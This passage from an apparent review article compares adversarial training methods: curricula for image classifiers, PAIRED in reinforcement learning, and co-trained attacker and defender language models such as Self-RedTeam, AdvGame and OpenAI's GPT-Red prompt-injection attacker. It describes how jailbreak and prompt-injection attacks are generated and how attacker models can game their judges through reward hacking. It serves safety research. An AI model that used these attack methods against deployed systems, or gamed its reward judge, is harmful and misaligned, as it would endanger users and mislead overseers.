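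The model could still fail against attacks with more steps than those used in training. To address this, Cai and colleagues rounded each input pixel to one of 16 values. They measured worst-case accuracy, the share of test pictures that the model classified correctly under every attack they tried. The attacks included PGD with up to 100 steps, a slower optimisation attack, and black-box attacks. On CIFAR-10, with a large network, DenseNet-161, worst-case accuracy was 69.27%, compared with 46.18% for Mądry and colleagues' method on the same network.

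### How much of the gain depends on rounding

Cai and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately. These are the worst-case accuracies for DenseNet-161 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Full pixel values | Rounded to 16 values |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case training | 46.18% | 47.04% |
| Curriculum only | 41.40% | 61.25% |
| Mixed batches only | 33.82% | 35.33% |
| Curriculum and mixed batches | 1.20% | 69.27% |

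With rounding, adding the curriculum to mixed batches nearly doubled accuracy, from 35.33% to 69.27%. The benefit was smaller in one of the SVHN tests, where the curriculum raised accuracy with mixed batches and rounding from 72.67% to 75.66%.

Without rounding, every version of the new method did worse than worst-case training, and the combination of curriculum and mixed batches failed almost completely, scoring 1.20%. The same model had classified 73.05% of pictures correctly under all attacks of up to seven steps. It had learned to resist the attacks it trained on but almost nothing stronger. One of the worst-case baselines on SVHN had the same weakness.

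Cai and colleagues attribute this to rounding, which leaves the attacker few options. The 16 permitted values are at least 16 brightness levels apart, twice the attacker's limit on CIFAR-10, so an attack can move a pixel by one permitted value at most. Strong and weak attacks therefore tend to produce the same altered pictures, and training on weak attacks already covers most of what a strong attack can do.

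Gradient masking could also explain the result, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had easily broken rounding when it was used as the only defence. They ran black-box tests, which give some protection against mistaking gradient masking for robustness, but they mention no attack that ignores the rounding step when computing gradients.

Later work didn't confirm the 69.27%. In *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019) trained a different large network with the curriculum. Its accuracy under 20-step PGD was 46.06%, close to the 45.8% for worst-case training. Under an attack by Carlini and Wagner that uses a different measure of error, its accuracy was 42.28%, below the 46.8% for worst-case training. They configured the method as in the original paper but don't mention rounding, so they may have tested the curriculum without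 it.

A harder standard test, AutoAttack, appeared in 2020. It runs four attacks, three white-box and one black-box, and counts a picture as correct only if the model withstands all four. *Get Fooled for the Right Reason* (Sarkar, Gali and colleagues, 2021) collected published scores for many defences but had no AutoAttack result for curriculum adversarial training. None of these later works reports one for the full method with rounding, so no stronger evaluation supports the 69.27%. The survey by Bai and colleagues lists that figure next to 45.80% for worst-case training without mentioning the rounding.

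### Measuring how close an attack is to the worst

Wang and colleagues doubted that the number of steps was a good measure of strength. Extra steps can overshoot, and they found that attacks with the same number of steps varied widely in quality. Their replacement, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), estimates how much further an attack could still raise the loss:

c = ε · ‖g‖₁ − ⟨x′ − x, g⟩

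Here x is the original picture, x′ is the altered one, ε is the largest change allowed per pixel, and g is the gradient of the loss at x′. The first term is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries in g. It estimates the total gain from changing every pixel by the full amount in the best direction. The second term estimates how much of that gain the attack has already made.

For example, suppose a picture has two pixels and an attack can change each by up to 8 levels. The loss rises by 0.02 for each level added to the first pixel and by 0.01 for each level taken from the second, so the available gain is 8 × 0.03 = 0.24. If the attack raises the first pixel by 8 and leaves the second alone, it gains 0.16, and c is the remaining 0.08. If it also lowers the second pixel by 8 and the gradient stays the same, c falls to 0. A lower c therefore means a stronger attack, and in Wang and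 colleagues' tests, accuracy fell steadily as c approached 0.

They used this measure to study worst-case training and noticed that the attacks came closest to the optimum early on, when the model was weakest. They suspected that the model was overfitting to these attacks. To check, they used a one-step attack instead for the first 20 of about 120 epochs and left the rest of training unchanged. The final model was more robust. This is the most direct evidence that strong attacks can do harm early in training, because only the early attacks changed. The result is also surprising because one-step attacks give false security when a developer relies on them throughout training.

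The full method, dynamic adversarial training, sets a threshold for c that falls linearly from 0.5 to 0 over the first 100 epochs and stays at 0 for the last 20. For each picture, the developer runs PGD for up to ten steps but stops once c reaches the current threshold. On the large network, accuracy under 20-step PGD was 48.70%, almost three points above worst-case training. Under the Carlini and Wagner attack, the lead was only half a point, 47.27% to 46.8%.

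Wang and colleagues also proved that the method converges, under assumptions about how smooth the loss is and how it curves within the permitted range. Their bound on the remaining error has one term that shrinks with more training and another, proportional to the largest c allowed, that doesn't. The bound is therefore tightest when c is small, meaning the attacks are close to optimal. This supports finishing with strong attacks, but the case for starting with weak ones depends on the experiments.

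### Stopping at the first success

Dynamic adversarial training raises attacker strength on a fixed schedule, whether or not the model has learned to resist the current attacks. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proposed friendly adversarial training, which sets the strength according to the model's mistakes.

The case for raising attacker strength gradually starts with a criticism of the worst-case objective. An attacker only needs the model to give a wrong answer, but PGD keeps altering the picture after that to make the answer as wrong as possible. In a simple two-class case, this can move the picture deep into the region of the other class's ordinary pictures. The model must then give different labels to pictures it represents almost identically. Zhang and colleagues saw this mixing inside a small network, where the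 representations of the two classes overlapped heavily under 20-step PGD but much less when each attack stopped at its first success.

Friendly adversarial training therefore looks for the altered picture with the lowest loss among those that the model misclassifies by at least a set margin. In practice, the developer runs PGD until the model gives the wrong answer, continues for τ more steps (usually between 0 and 3), then stops. If the model never gives the wrong answer, the attack runs for all its steps, as in worst-case training. Early in training, one or two steps are often enough. As the model improves, attacks need more steps to succeed, so their strength rises without a preset schedule. Stopping early also saves computation.

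Zhang and colleagues compared their results with the scores that Wang and colleagues had reported. When both methods trained with a limit of 8 brightness levels, friendly training was about as robust as worst-case training (46.13% versus 45.80% under 20-step PGD), and its main gain was on unaltered pictures. Its robustness rose to 49.86% when they doubled its training limit to 16, but the limit for worst-case training was still 8 in that comparison. However, they also found that worst-case training on a smaller network broke down at large limits while friendly training kept working. Friendly training may therefore help most when the developer wants protection against changes too large for worst-case training to handle.

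### Keeping up with a stronger model

The methods so far weaken attacks that would be too hard for the model. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Strength-Adaptive Adversarial Training*, were more concerned about the end of training, when attacks within a fixed limit may be too easy. A change of 8 levels that easily fools a new model may rarely fool a well-trained one. They argue that the model then specialises in resisting weak attacks and loses resistance to strong ones.

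They measure difficulty by the loss. The developer chooses a minimum loss ρ. For each picture, the permitted change starts at zero and grows by 2 levels at a time, with three PGD steps each time, until the loss reaches ρ or the change reaches a maximum. A loss of 1.5 means the model gives the correct label a probability of about 22%. As the model becomes more robust, an attack needs a larger change to reach the same loss, so the permitted change grows too. Training failed to converge when ρ was above 2.2. At a loss of 2.2, the model gives the correct label a probability of 11%, hardly better than guessing among CIFAR-10's ten categories.

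Yu and colleagues tested the two effects of this rule separately and found that they changed robustness in opposite directions. One version only weakened attacks on pictures that were easy to attack, with the usual maximum of 8 levels. The other only strengthened attacks on pictures that were hard to attack, with a higher maximum.

### Results under AutoAttack

In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained the same network with the same settings, changing only how attacker strength varied. The table combines their results with those of Yu and colleagues. All tests use CIFAR-10 and allow changes of up to 8 levels. The two groups used different PGD tests, so PGD scores are comparable only within each group.

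| Group | Attacks in training | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang | Fixed strength | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Pang | Friendly-style early stopping, three schedules | 52.65–53.22% | 45.96–46.60% |
| Pang | Permitted change raised from zero over the first 10, 15 or 20 epochs | 53.27–53.65% | 48.17–48.48% |
| Yu | Fixed strength | 52.59% | 48.23% |
| Yu | Weaker attacks on easy pictures | 52.87% | 45.54% |
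| Yu | Stronger attacks on hard pictures, best setting | 56.31% | 48.86% |

Two groups independently found that stopping attacks early during training lowers accuracy under AutoAttack by two to three points. Most of that loss would not have shown up under PGD alone. In Yu and colleagues' test, the model trained on weakened attacks even scored slightly higher under PGD. This casts doubt on the earlier results for friendly and dynamic adversarial training, because those results relied on PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack.

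Pang and colleagues raised the permitted change gradually, and it made almost no difference. Their schedule is simpler than either curriculum or dynamic adversarial training and reaches full strength within 20 of 110 epochs, so a slower or better-designed one might do more. But it is a fair test of the basic claim that a model benefits from training on weaker attacks first.

Strengthening the later attacks helped a little. The gain of 0.63 points is larger than the variation between repeated runs, which was under 0.15, but it is the best of 19 settings, only eight of which beat fixed strength. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also fell. Yu and colleagues got a similar gain, from 49.96% to 50.67%, when they added the method to a stronger form of adversarial training that also perturbs the model's parameters. Neither result shows whether the schedule or the higher maximum produced the gain, because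 their AutoAttack comparison has no model trained throughout at a fixed limit of 14 levels, the maximum in their best setting.

Sarkar and colleagues' collection of scores lists friendly training at 53.51% under AutoAttack, compared with 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' method, but the friendly training row can't show what the schedule contributed. The row also lists 49.86% under 20-step PGD, and a single network would very rarely do better against AutoAttack than against PGD, so friendly training's two scores almost certainly come from different networks.

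Training settings are another reason to distrust small leads. Pang and colleagues found that a slight change in weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, could reduce accuracy under attack by more than seven points. Cai's, Wang's and Zhang's groups each used a different weight decay, and Cai's group trained for 300 epochs while the other two trained for 120. These differences could easily produce a lead of one to three points over someone else's published score. Pang and colleagues caution that their findings may not hold for other datasets.

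A simpler remedy for the memorisation that motivated curricula is to stop training when accuracy under attack on held-back pictures peaks. This alone matched the gains from almost all the proposed improvements to adversarial training in earlier benchmarks. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the fixed-strength model scored 48.23% under AutoAttack at its peak and 42.88% at the end of training. With stronger attacks on hard pictures, the score fell only from 48.86% to 47.17%, so a rising maximum does reduce memorisation. But a developer who keeps the best version of the fixed-strength model gets most of the same benefit.

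### Opponents that set impossible tasks

The strongest evidence against pure worst-case training comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained agents to reach a goal in a grid of obstacles while seeing only the area near them. They compared layouts chosen at random, by an opponent trained to minimise the agent's reward, and by an opponent trained to maximise the agent's regret.

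The worst-case opponent learned to build mazes whose goal the agent couldn't reach. The agent learns nothing from such mazes, because it gets the same reward whatever it does. They also make the worst-case objective useless for telling skilled agents from incompetent ones, because every agent scores zero in its worst case if one maze is impossible.

Regret is the difference between the best reward possible in a maze and the reward the agent gets. Nobody knows the best possible reward in advance, so Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates it by training a second agent on the same mazes:

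regret = reward of the second agent − reward of the first agent

The opponent and the second agent try to raise regret, and the first agent tries to lower it. In an impossible maze both agents fail and regret is zero, so the opponent gains nothing by building one. Because the agents get more reward for reaching the goal quickly, the opponent gains most from the easiest maze that the second agent can solve and the first can't. Once the first agent learns to solve it, the opponent has to find a harder one, so the opponent's learning produces the curriculum without a preset schedule. Friendly adversarial training is similar in that it stops at the first change that fools the model.

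Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents on layouts designed by people, with 50 trials for each method. In one called Labyrinth, agents trained on random layouts never reached the goal, those trained against the worst-case opponent reached it in 10% of trials, and those trained with PAIRED reached it in 40%. In a harder maze, only the PAIRED agents reached the goal, in 18% of trials.

They also proved that minimising the largest regret selects a strategy that succeeds wherever success is possible, provided such a strategy exists and success and failure are clearly separated in reward. Minimising the worst loss doesn't guarantee this. However, the theorem assumes that the developer finds the minimum, and training several agents against one another may never converge.

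A second experiment shows that raising an opponent's strength gradually can fail. Dennis and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to hop while an opponent pushed on its joints. They let the opponent's maximum force grow from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength over 300 rounds of training, then removed the remaining controls. The worst-case opponent drove the robot's reward to zero, and it stayed there for the rest of training. The gradual start had not prepared the robot for an opponent it couldn't beat, while the PAIRED opponent kept the task possible.

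How far this applies to safety training depends on whether a good response exists. For most jailbreaks one does, because the model can usually refuse a disguised harmful request. The task becomes impossible when an attacker can make a harmful request identical to a harmless one. An attacker who can shift embeddings without limit can do this, just as an attacker who can turn every picture grey can defeat any classifier. Embedding attacks therefore need the limit ε, and a developer who raises ε on a schedule has to stop before it is large enough to make the two requests identical.

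### Few tests on language models

Few studies of language models directly compare raising attacker strength on a schedule with using a fixed mix of attacks. In the work on worst-case training, the nearest result comes from Dékány and colleagues, who found that MixAT was much less effective when they computed all its attacks in advance, against the untrained model. This supports Yu and colleagues' point that attacks become less effective as a model learns. But the experiment doesn't test a curriculum, because MixAT recomputes its attacks against the current model without a planned increase in their strength.

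Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that existing adversarial training produces attacks that all lead to similar harmful behaviour. They let the attacker search for many kinds of harmful behaviour without a preset target, and report better resistance to jailbreaks. *Jailbreak-R1* (2025) uses a curriculum, but for the attacker, which trains against three weakened versions of a target model, from least to most safe.

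A developer who wanted to try a curriculum on a language model would first need a measure of difficulty. FOSC requires gradients and a fixed limit on the size of the change, so it could work for embedding attacks but not for rewordings. Friendly adversarial training's rule of stopping at the first success could apply to any attack that improves a prompt in stages, if a judge can check each stage. Yu and colleagues' minimum loss may be the easiest to adapt, because a developer can compute the probability of a particular harmful answer for any prompt. However, a prompt that makes that answer unlikely may still produce a different harmful one.

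## The case for training an attacker and the model together

With co-training, the developer doesn't need to measure how hard each attack is. The developer trains an attacker model by rewarding it for prompts that make the defender fail. Once the defender learns to resist a kind of attack, that kind no longer earns a reward, so the attacker has to find another. Supporters argue that this keeps the attacks at about the right difficulty without anyone having to set it.

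### Where attack prompts enter training

In RLHF, the model answers prompts from a pool, and developers bring attacks into training by adding them to this pool. The attacker distribution P is the mix of attacks in the pool. Developers don't have to write a good answer to each attack, because the reward model scores whatever the model produces. They have found several ways to fill the pool with attacks.

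The simplest way to get attacks for training is to have people write them. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) released 38,961 such attacks with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*. They tested models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Among those trained with RLHF, larger models were harder to attack, while three other types of model showed no such trend. But Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) argue in *GPT-Red* that models trained on a fixed set of limited size quickly overfit to its attack patterns and remain vulnerable to an attacker that adapts.

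In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a model write the attacks instead. They trained it by reinforcement learning, with rewards from a classifier that detects toxic text. The attacker improved during training, but the target model stayed the same.

Later systems trained an attacker, used its prompts to train the defender, then repeated the process with the new defender. One example is MART, or multi-round automatic red-teaming (Ge et al., 2023). According to *CHASE* (2026), such systems typically relied on fixed attack templates or on imitating examples, which limited the variety of attacks they could discover.

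Joint online training avoids long rounds. Throughout training, the attacker writes new prompts, the defender answers them, and the developer updates both on the results, so each attack targets a nearly current version of the defender.

### A curriculum without a schedule

The argument about difficulty is easiest to see in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method. For each prompt, the developer samples a group of answers and computes an advantage for each one:

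A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the answer's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer out of four earns 1 and the others earn 0, its advantage is 1.73 and theirs is −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

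Suppose an attack works 1% of the time and the developer samples eight answers to it. All eight will resist the attack 92% of the time, and the defender then learns nothing. For an attack that works half the time, the chance that all eight answers resist or all eight fail is below 1%. The most useful attacks are therefore those that sometimes work, and these change as the defender improves. Training pushes a learning attacker to keep up, since it gets no reward for attacks that have stopped working.

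The attacker has less incentive to avoid attacks that are too hard for the defender. An attack that always works earns full reward, even though the defender may learn nothing from failing the same way every time. PAIRED's regret measure guarded against the same problem with unsolvable mazes. Co-training instead relies on the defender finding a good response, such as a refusal, often enough to learn from it.

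Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker and a defender together in controlled experiments at OpenAI. The attacker wrote messages to make the defender break its standing instructions. As expected, the attacker's success rate rose when it found new approaches and dipped when the defender learned to resist them. Simple attacks appeared early and more elaborate ones later. Defenders trained this way also became more robust on held-out tests than defenders trained against an attacker that didn't learn, even one that could try out its attacks before submitting them.

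### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, introduced, uses a single language model as both attacker and defender. A round goes as follows:

1. Draw a seed, which is a plain request that is either harmful or harmless.
2. Instruct the model to act as the attacker and rewrite the seed. A harmful seed should become harder to recognise but keep its aim. A harmless seed should look suspicious but stay harmless.
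3. Instruct the same model to act as the defender and answer the rewritten prompt, without access to the attacker's reasoning.
4. Have a separate judge model label whether the prompt is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.
5. Compute a reward for each role and update the model on both.

Liu and colleagues used 26,000 seed prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The attacker rewrote half of each kind, and the rest went straight to the defender. The harmless prompts keep the defender from refusing everything.

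The reward has one part for harm, worth h, and one for refusing at the right time, worth f:

| Prompt | Answer | Defender's reward | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | h + f | −h − f |
| Harmful | Harmless, but not a refusal | h − f | −h + f |
| Harmful | Harmful | −h − f | h + f |
| Harmless | Harmless, not a refusal | h + f | −h − f |
| Harmless | Refusal | h − f | −h + f |
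| Harmless | Harmful | −h + f | h − f |

The game is zero-sum because the two roles' rewards in every row add up to zero. Separately from the game, both roles get a small reward for using the required format, and the attacker gets another for preserving the seed's intent. Without the reward for preserving intent, the attacker could turn harmless seeds into harmful prompts and upset the balance between harmless and harmful prompts.

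A single model has to learn both roles from opposite rewards, and Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalize the rewards for each role separately. They also mixed in supervised training on the model's own earlier answers, because reinforcement learning on the game alone made the model worse at conversation.

### What the equilibrium theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues support their design with a theorem about a simplified version of the game. The defender earns a reward r of −1 for an unsafe answer and between 0 and 1 for a safe one, and the attacker earns −r. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The theorem states that at a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every possible prompt safely. The proof is short:

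1. Suppose that the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt.
2. An attacker that always sent this prompt would hold the defender to −1, the lowest possible reward. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the defender's reward at equilibrium is −1.
3. A defender that refused everything would earn at least 0. The defender could therefore gain by switching, which contradicts the assumption that the pair was at equilibrium.

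The last step assumes that a refusal earns zero reward because it is safe but unhelpful. Liu and colleagues consider this consistent with most reward models used in RLHF, which rate both harm and helpfulness. If an unhelpful refusal scored as low as a harmful answer, the model being trained could not avoid that low score by refusing everything, and the proof would fail.

The proof also assumes that the defender always gives the same answer to a given prompt, but language models usually choose their words partly at random. For random answers, the same reasoning shows only that the average reward on each prompt is at least zero. If a prompt drew an unsafe answer a quarter of the time and an excellent safe one otherwise, its average reward would be 0.5, which is possible at equilibrium. Someone who tried that prompt ten times would very probably get an unsafe answer at least once.

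Training may never reach an equilibrium anyway. Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't guarantee that training converges to one. Two learners can fail to reach equilibrium even in a simple game. Suppose one player chooses x to make the product xy small, and the other chooses y to make it large. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both players repeatedly take a step of size η in the direction that helps them, each step multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by √(1 + η²), so they spiral away from it.

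A trained attacker is also more limited than the one in the proof, which can send any prompt. It can send only prompts it has learned to write, so the defender isn't trained against dangerous prompts that the attacker never discovers. "Safe" here also means safe according to the judge model, which can make mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that co-training makes real progress without reaching equilibrium. In OpenAI's controlled experiments, later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every version of the defender. If the two had been cycling through the same strategies, the later attackers would have lost their ability to beat older defenders.

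### Self-play against fixed prompts

Liu and colleagues compared self-play with the same kind of reinforcement learning on a fixed set of prompts. They tested Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, on WildJailbreak's disguised harmful requests. The original model gave harmful answers to 74.2% of them, compared with 50.5% after training on fixed prompts and 37.2% after self-play. Both trained versions included the supervised training. Without it, the gap was wider, at 51.4% for fixed prompts and 27.2% for self-play.

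The table gives attack success rates for four models, all with the supervised training. DAN is a collection of role-play jailbreaks.

| Model | WildJailbreak, fixed prompts | WildJailbreak, self-play | DAN, fixed prompts | DAN, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65.5% | 53.9% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.6% | 48.9% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
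| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% | 21.4% | 23.0% | 23.9% |

Self-play did better on WildJailbreak for every model but was no better on DAN for any of them. The training seeds also came from WildJailbreak, though from a different part than the test, so the advantage was on material close to the training data.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from the attacker's learning. Liu and colleagues describe the comparison model as trained on static attacks, but the training prompts they list are plain harmful and harmless requests. If that model saw only plain requests, the self-play model may have done better simply because it trained on disguised ones. A fairer test would train the comparison model against an attacker that doesn't improve. Later experiments with another system, AdvGame, included this test.

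The evidence that the attacker benefits from a learning opponent is stronger. When Liu and colleagues trained only the attacker, against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks ended up using one tactic. That tactic kept working because the defender never changed, so the attacker had no need to find others. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks. The attacker trained alone also strayed from its task, and its rewritten prompts kept the seed prompt's original intent only about 60% of the time.

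Self-play helped less against attacks spread over several messages. It reduced the success rate of an automated attack that plans a three-turn conversation from 88% to 62% on the smallest of three Qwen models, from 88% to 80% on the middle one and from 76% to 66% on the largest. The test used 50 harmful requests, so on the middle model the attack succeeded on 40 requests instead of 44. On the same models, the success rate of an attack that repeatedly refines a single message fell by between 39% and 51% in relative terms. Self-RedTeam's attacker writes only one message per round, so the defender never trains on longer conversations.

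### Separate models with different goals

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) introduce AdvGame in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* and object to two of Self-RedTeam's main choices. They argue that a model that can write harmful attacks on instruction is necessarily unsafe as a defender. Sharing parameters may also mix up the roles, for example by teaching the attacker to refuse. AdvGame therefore trains two separate models. In the Llama experiments, the attacker was a version of the model with its refusals removed, because the standard version refused to write attacks.

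They also reject zero-sum rewards, because these can make the attacker's job too easy. Suppose that the defender loses whenever its answer is neither a good deflection nor a helpful reply. The attacker can then win by getting the defender to produce gibberish, which teaches the defender little about safety. AdvGame gives the two models different goals instead:

| Seed | The defender earns reward for | The attacker earns reward for |
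|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Deflecting with safe, related information | Getting the defender to comply |
| Harmless | Complying helpfully | Getting the defender to deflect |

Gibberish achieves none of these goals, because the attacker gains only when the defender treats a harmful request as harmless or a harmless one as harmful. The objection applies less to Self-RedTeam's rewards than to zero-sum games in general, since under Self-RedTeam's reward table a gibberish reply to a harmless prompt is a win for the defender. If the defender replies to a harmful prompt with gibberish, it still doesn't get the refusal reward.

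AdvGame's judge compares answers in pairs. For each seed, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender writes two answers to each. The judge picks the better answer to each prompt, then compares those two answers to choose between the prompts. A prompt that changes the seed's meaning always loses to one that preserves it. Paulus and colleagues argue that language models are more reliable at choosing between two answers than at scoring one on its own, and that comparisons leave less room for reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without behaving better.

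The updates use direct preference optimization (DPO). For a winning answer w and a losing answer l, the loss is

−log s( β · [ log( π(w) / π₀(w) ) − log( π(l) / π₀(l) ) ] )

where π is the probability the current model gives an answer, π₀ is the probability the original model gave it, β is a constant, and s is the logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to prefer the winner over the loser more strongly than the original did.

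Paulus and colleagues also analyse an idealised defender that can learn a separate response to every prompt. Its best response to each prompt doesn't depend on the attacker. On this view, the attacker matters because real training covers only a small share of possible prompts, and the attacker determines which ones.

They changed one part of the method at a time on Qwen2.5-7B to test what each part contributes. One part is parameter averaging, in which a running average of the model's recent versions, rather than the latest version, generates the answers used for training. The table gives attack success rates, so lower is better.

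| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 31.6% | 69.6% | 36.3% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.3% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| AdvGame, attacker doesn't improve | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| AdvGame, scores instead of comparisons | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| AdvGame, no parameter averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The row in which the attacker learned to write prompts in the right format, but not to make them more effective, provides the fairer test of co-training that Self-RedTeam lacked. Compared with that row, letting the attacker improve roughly halved the failures on WildJailbreak and cut those on DAN by a third, but made almost no difference on HarmBench. The choice of judge and the parameter averaging both mattered more, and a developer could use either without an attacker that learns.

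AdvGame's large lead over Self-RedTeam is harder to interpret. Paulus and colleagues allowed each run up to 48 hours on 16 GPUs, whereas Liu and colleagues needed two to four hours on four GPUs of the same type. AdvGame also used a much larger judge. AdvGame had no lead against GCG, the automated search for harmful text (25.3% versus 23.4%). AdvGame's attacker writes only readable prompts, and Paulus and colleagues deliberately left unreadable ones out of scope.

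### Keeping the attacker strong and varied

Co-training can fail if one side gets too far ahead. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that when both models started untrained, the defender dominated, because deflecting a weak attack is easier than discovering a strong one. The defender's rewards were nearly all the same, so GRPO gave it little to learn from. Their method first trains the attacker alone, then alternates between updating the attacker for ten steps and the defender for ten steps, keeping the other model fixed. Paulus and colleagues had found GRPO unstable for co-training, but these runs were stable.

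Bullwinkel and colleagues repeated the experiment with three random seeds, with and without the attacker's head start. Attack success on WildJailbreak averaged 21.8% with the head start and 32.1% without it. But the runs without it had a standard deviation of 16.9 points, so three runs are too few to establish the size of the benefit. The model also did better on the other three safety tests when the attacker had the head start.

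A stronger attacker also produced a stronger defender. A Qwen2.5-7B defender failed on 31.7% of the WildJailbreak attacks after training against an attacker of its own size, and on 21.2% after training against a 14B one. The defender trained against the larger attacker also refused more harmless requests. These results fit the worst-case argument, but the difference on DAN was small (25.7% versus 24.0%).

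These results aren't directly comparable with AdvGame's apparently better 8.5% on WildJailbreak, because the two groups used different judges. For the original model, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured 85.9%, while Paulus and colleagues measured 69.6%.

Even when the defender was learning too, the attacker settled on a narrow set of approaches, which Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest may explain the weak results on DAN. They tried two ways to keep the attacker's word choices more random. One increased variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the dominant strategy unchanged. An attacker can vary its wording widely while repeating the same idea, so they propose rewarding new strategies directly or training against many different defenders.

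An attacker can also learn to exploit the judge. Both Bullwinkel and colleagues and *CHASE* use rewards that multiply several scores. If a judge gives an answer 0.9 for harmfulness and 0 for relevance to the attacker's goal, the average is 0.45 but the product is 0, so the attacker gets no reward for drawing out harmful text unrelated to the request. *CHASE* also warns that the defender may stop being useful, and addresses this by training it in two stages.

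### GPT-Red

OpenAI trained an attacker and a model together at a much larger scale with GPT-Red, an attacker that mainly writes prompt injections. Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for a recent GPT-5 product. They call it the largest published run of reinforcement learning for safety. They don't give the compute in GPU hours. For comparison, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 reports the equivalent of over 700,000 A100 GPU hours spent on automated searches for universal jailbreaks alone.

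In each round, a defender works on an ordinary task, such as web research or coding, and GPT-Red may alter one thing the defender reads. GPT-Red can test drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final attack. Automatic checks reject any attack that changes something a real attacker couldn't reach, and GPT-Red earns no reward for rejected attacks. The defender earns reward for resisting the attack and completing the task, so it can't do well by stopping work.

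Wallace and colleagues first tried this with a single defender, and the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. They then trained the attacker against many defenders, including some that were highly robust to different types of attack. An approach that works on one defender may fail on the next, so the attacker has to probe each one for its weaknesses. To test whether it did, they trained an early version against nine defenders and replayed the attacks it had found for one defender against the other eight. These attacks often failed against the others, which suggests that the attacker had tailored them.

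The finished attacker was far more successful than human red-teamers. OpenAI recreated a 2025 competition in which people had attacked AI agents, using scenarios and goals that GPT-Red had not trained on. *GPT-Red* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of the system, reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human red-teamers. Some of that gap comes from being able to test attacks on the defender rather than from training. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could test its drafts. GPT-Red did better still with the same access. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red doesn't try.

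OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to write prompt injections for the training of GPT-5.6, the model it released, so GPT-5.6 itself wasn't co-trained. This keeps GPT-Red's attacking skills out of a public product and addresses Paulus and colleagues' concern about shared parameters. GPT-5.6 is therefore evidence that co-training is a good way to build an attacker, but only indirect evidence that it's a good way to build a defender. Over several releases, the process resembles MART's alternating rounds, because each new model helps train the next attacker.

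Wallace and colleagues sorted one set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also tested it on entire datasets, and on agentic coding as a whole, after leaving these out of training. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in every test, and 89% in the best one. The results suggest that a model can gain some resistance to the strongest attacks without training on them, although even the weaker attacks came from an unusually strong attacker.

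When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 afresh in the recreated competition, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. Only 0.05% of its direct injections, which arrive in the user's own message, succeeded. Among earlier OpenAI models, the older ones did worse. But OpenAI did not compare GPT-5.6 with a copy trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so other improvements may account for part of the gain. GPT-Red had also trained less on jailbreaks, images and longer conversations, so the results for prompt injection may not hold there.

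### Gemini and attacks made in advance

A year earlier, Google had hardened its Gemini 2.5 model against prompt injection without training an attacker alongside it. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe three steps:

1. Create many realistic conversations in which the model uses tools such as email and has access to private information.
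2. Run several automated attacks to find injections that make the model leak the information.
3. Produce a safe answer to each successful attack by adding a warning to the model's instructions, then keep the answers that ignore the injection and complete the user's task.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 on the results, with supervised training and reinforcement learning. Shi and colleagues then ran three automated attacks against the new model in two scenarios, adapting each attack to it. One scenario involved email, which was part of the training, and the other involved a calendar, which wasn't. Across the six combinations of attack and scenario, the attacks' average success rate fell from 89% on Gemini 2.0 to 42% on Gemini 2.5.

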